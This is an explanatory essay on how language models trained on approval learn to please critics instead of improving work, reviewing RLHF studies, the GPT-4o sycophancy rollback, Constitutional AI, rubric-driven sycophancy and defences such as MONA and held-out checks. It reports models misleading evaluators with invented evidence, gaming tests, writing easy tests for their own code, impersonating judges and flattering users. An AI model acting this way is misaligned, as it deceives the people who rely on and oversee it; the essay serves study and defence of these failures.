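In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models and then tested how well people could judge their output. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

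The researchers used three rewards. The first imitated people's judgements of similar arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate research, and the second imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena. The third was for programs, where they had too few human judgements to imitate. It rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

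| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong: before / after | Wrong outputs accepted: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there can't come from a change in which problems it failed. In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time.

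The trained models' arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

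When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But someone supervising a capable model today may also have only minutes to check work that would take hours to verify.

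### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

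Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI gave more weight to those results. The checks it used to decide whether to release a model did not include a test for sycophancy.

This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so the account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. It still illustrates why a trial that measures whether users like a model can miss sycophancy, since flattery may raise the model's score.

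### Both signals in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used critique and then approval to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without being evasive. They replaced people's ratings of harm with 16 written principles.

In the critique stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, it recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it wrote that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It revised the reply, and the researchers trained a new model on such revisions. The training examples left out the critiques, as in the later method for summaries.

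In the approval stage, the new model wrote two replies to each request, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, together with people's judgements of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The approval stage had the larger effect on harmlessness, as judged by crowdworkers. But models trained for too long in this stage showed a typical fault of approval training. They became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful requests. The phrase had presumably helped a reply win a comparison, but repeating it did not make the replies safer.

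The evidence that the critiques themselves helped is weaker. Many were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. A capable model can already work out what to change from an instruction to remove harmful content, so a critique may add little.

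Approval also depends on what raters are told to value. In the team's earlier research, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often gave stock refusals. For the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer refusals that included an explanation. The older kind of assistant was then rated less harmless late in its training, and they suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

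### Sycophancy from rubrics, and in recent models

Models now do much of the rating, using written criteria called rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For each value, they also prepared a rubric that favoured its opposite.

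They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric and counted how often it agreed with claims that it should have challenged. All 20 models trained to express a value agreed with such claims more often than their counterparts trained on the opposite. The average was 39.9% for models trained to express a value, 36.9% for their counterparts, and 37.9% after training with a neutral rubric. The difference between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

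The effect is small, even though the researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. But the difference was still growing when training stopped, and companies train far larger models for longer. A developer who writes "be supportive" into a rubric should therefore also state what the model should do when the user is wrong.

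The same paper tested 14 commercial and open models, the newest from early 2026. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of wrongly agreeing ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Developers don't publish enough about their training to explain this range, but the low figures show that a widely used assistant doesn't have to be sycophantic.

Two further results suggest that the models adjust to the person they are talking to. They wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time with users who seemed unreceptive to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time with those who seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the average rate by 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

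These users and their profiles were artificial. The experiment also didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show that approval training caused the pattern. However, the preference data fit that explanation, since raters favoured agreeable replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

### How far the distinction holds

The reason to treat critique and approval as different signals is that a model can check a critique and reject it if it's mistaken, but can't dispute a low rating. In their comparison, Song and colleagues also found that a model learns more from an explanation than from a verdict alone.

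Learning from critique becomes training for approval as soon as the critic's satisfaction is the reward. This happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, where the author model learned to impersonate its judge.

Written feedback alone doesn't prevent a model from learning to seek approval. Suppose a customer's feedback on a business plan is "be more positive about my idea". Imitation learning from language feedback would have the model write flattering revisions, pick the one that best incorporates the feedback, and train on it. No step in the procedure checks whether the idea is good. The result would be much the same as training the model on a five-star rating of the flattering version.

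Developers who discarded people's ratings would lose information about quality. People in Sharma and colleagues' data favoured truthful replies, and comparisons between summaries gave a model information that was missing from written feedback. The quality of a story or a letter also depends largely on whether readers like it.

It is therefore more useful to ask what decides the reward than whether the signal consists of words or numbers.

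| Signal | The critic or rater decides what training reinforces | A separate check decides |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Imitation learning from language feedback; revisions in Constitutional AI | RL from Text Feedback on puzzles and mathematics |
| Verdict or score | RLHF; preferences in Constitutional AI | Rewards for correct answers or passed tests |

In the middle column, a model can get a higher reward by changing the critic's opinion of the work without improving it, whereas in the right-hand column it has to satisfy the check. The check is safer only if it is thorough. Wen and colleagues' programming reward came from running tests, but with only two easy tests, it was as easy to exploit as a hurried reader's approval.

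### Keeping critique apart from reward

The simplest way to separate learning from critique from training for approval is to reward the author model for being correct after revision, regardless of the critic's rating. Suppose the model's answer of £28.80 is correct, but the critic's answer is £34.80. Switching to £34.80 might earn the model full marks from the critic but would earn nothing from an answer key, while keeping £28.80 would earn full marks from the key. This reward favours accepting sound advice and rejecting unsound advice, without favouring agreement or disagreement in general. Developers have used the same kind of reward to train critics, but it requires tasks with answers they can check.

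For other work, developers can have one critic comment on the draft and a separate grader, who hasn't seen the comments, score the final version. The author model then gains nothing by persuading the critic to be lenient. This separation works best when the grader uses evidence that the critic can't influence, such as tests that neither the critic nor the author model has seen. If the critic and grader are copies of one model, they probably share its biases and may overrate the same work.

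MONA (short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses an overseer's approval in training but limits what a model can gain by influencing that approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so a model can learn to set up a high score several steps in advance. Under MONA, the overseer rates each action when the model takes it, including how useful it is likely to be later, and the action gets no credit for later rewards.

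Suppose an author model chooses a reviewer for its report and then receives that reviewer's score. A strict reviewer would give 0.6 and a lenient one 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the choice based on the score that follows, so the model learns to pick the lenient reviewer. With MONA, the overseer might rate choosing the strict reviewer at 0.8 and choosing the lenient one at 0.3, because a strict review is more likely to improve the report. The model then learns to pick the strict reviewer, even though its report will score lower.

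In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests that its program could pass, but MONA did not.

MONA doesn't stop a model from gaining approval within a single step, for instance by flattering the overseer in its report. It also depends on the overseer's foresight, because a good early action goes unrewarded if the overseer can't see its value. It therefore suits decisions that a person can judge in advance, which probably include whether to ask for a strict review.

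### Three tests for a model trained on feedback

Three tests of a model's behaviour would help a developer tell whether it has learned to improve its work or to please its critics. The developer can't tell this from the name of the training method.

A developer could test whether training for approval discourages a model from seeking criticism that lowers its rating. On each task, the developer would let the model request a review before submitting. The review improves the work, but the rater sees the critic's objections and marks the work down for them. If the model requests fewer reviews after training on ratings, but a model trained on correctness doesn't, approval training has probably discouraged it from asking. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Anthropic and the ARIA researchers counted how often models ask for advice, but asking didn't affect any rating.

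**Does the model choose lenient critics?** Suppose 70% of its answers are right and it can choose between two critics whose records it knows.

| Critic | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Answers accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 69% |
| Lenient | 20% | 2% | 93% |

The strict critic finds four times as many errors, so it is the better choice for correcting work. A model rewarded whenever the critic accepts an answer would get more reward with the lenient one. But a model might also choose the lenient critic because it raises fewer false alarms. To distinguish these reasons, the developer could repeat the test with rewards based on an answer key. This experiment also seems to be missing from the literature. The closest evidence is the "reviewer-pleasing bias" in Google's mathematics system, but the models there didn't choose their reviewers.

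Researchers have tested several times whether independent checks improve along with the critic's score, and often they did not. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval rose but correctness did not. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used an independent check, grading models trained on their rubrics with a separate procedure that was told which of the users' claims were valid.

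Developers can build this test into training by setting aside some checks that never affect the reward and plotting the results beside the critic's score. If the score keeps rising after the results on those checks stop improving, further training is probably teaching the model to please the critic. Where there is no answer key, an expert with plenty of time could check a small sample instead.

In Song and colleagues' creative-writing experiments, self-distillation raised the model's score by 4.6 points out of 10 on LitBench, the story-writing data it had trained on, but by only 1.0 on WritingBench, which also includes other kinds of writing. The smaller gain may mean only that practice on stories doesn't carry over fully to other writing. But model judges gave both scores, so it could also mean that some of the improvement on LitBench came from learning what its judge scored highly. Blind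 comparisons by experienced readers would help distinguish between these explanations.
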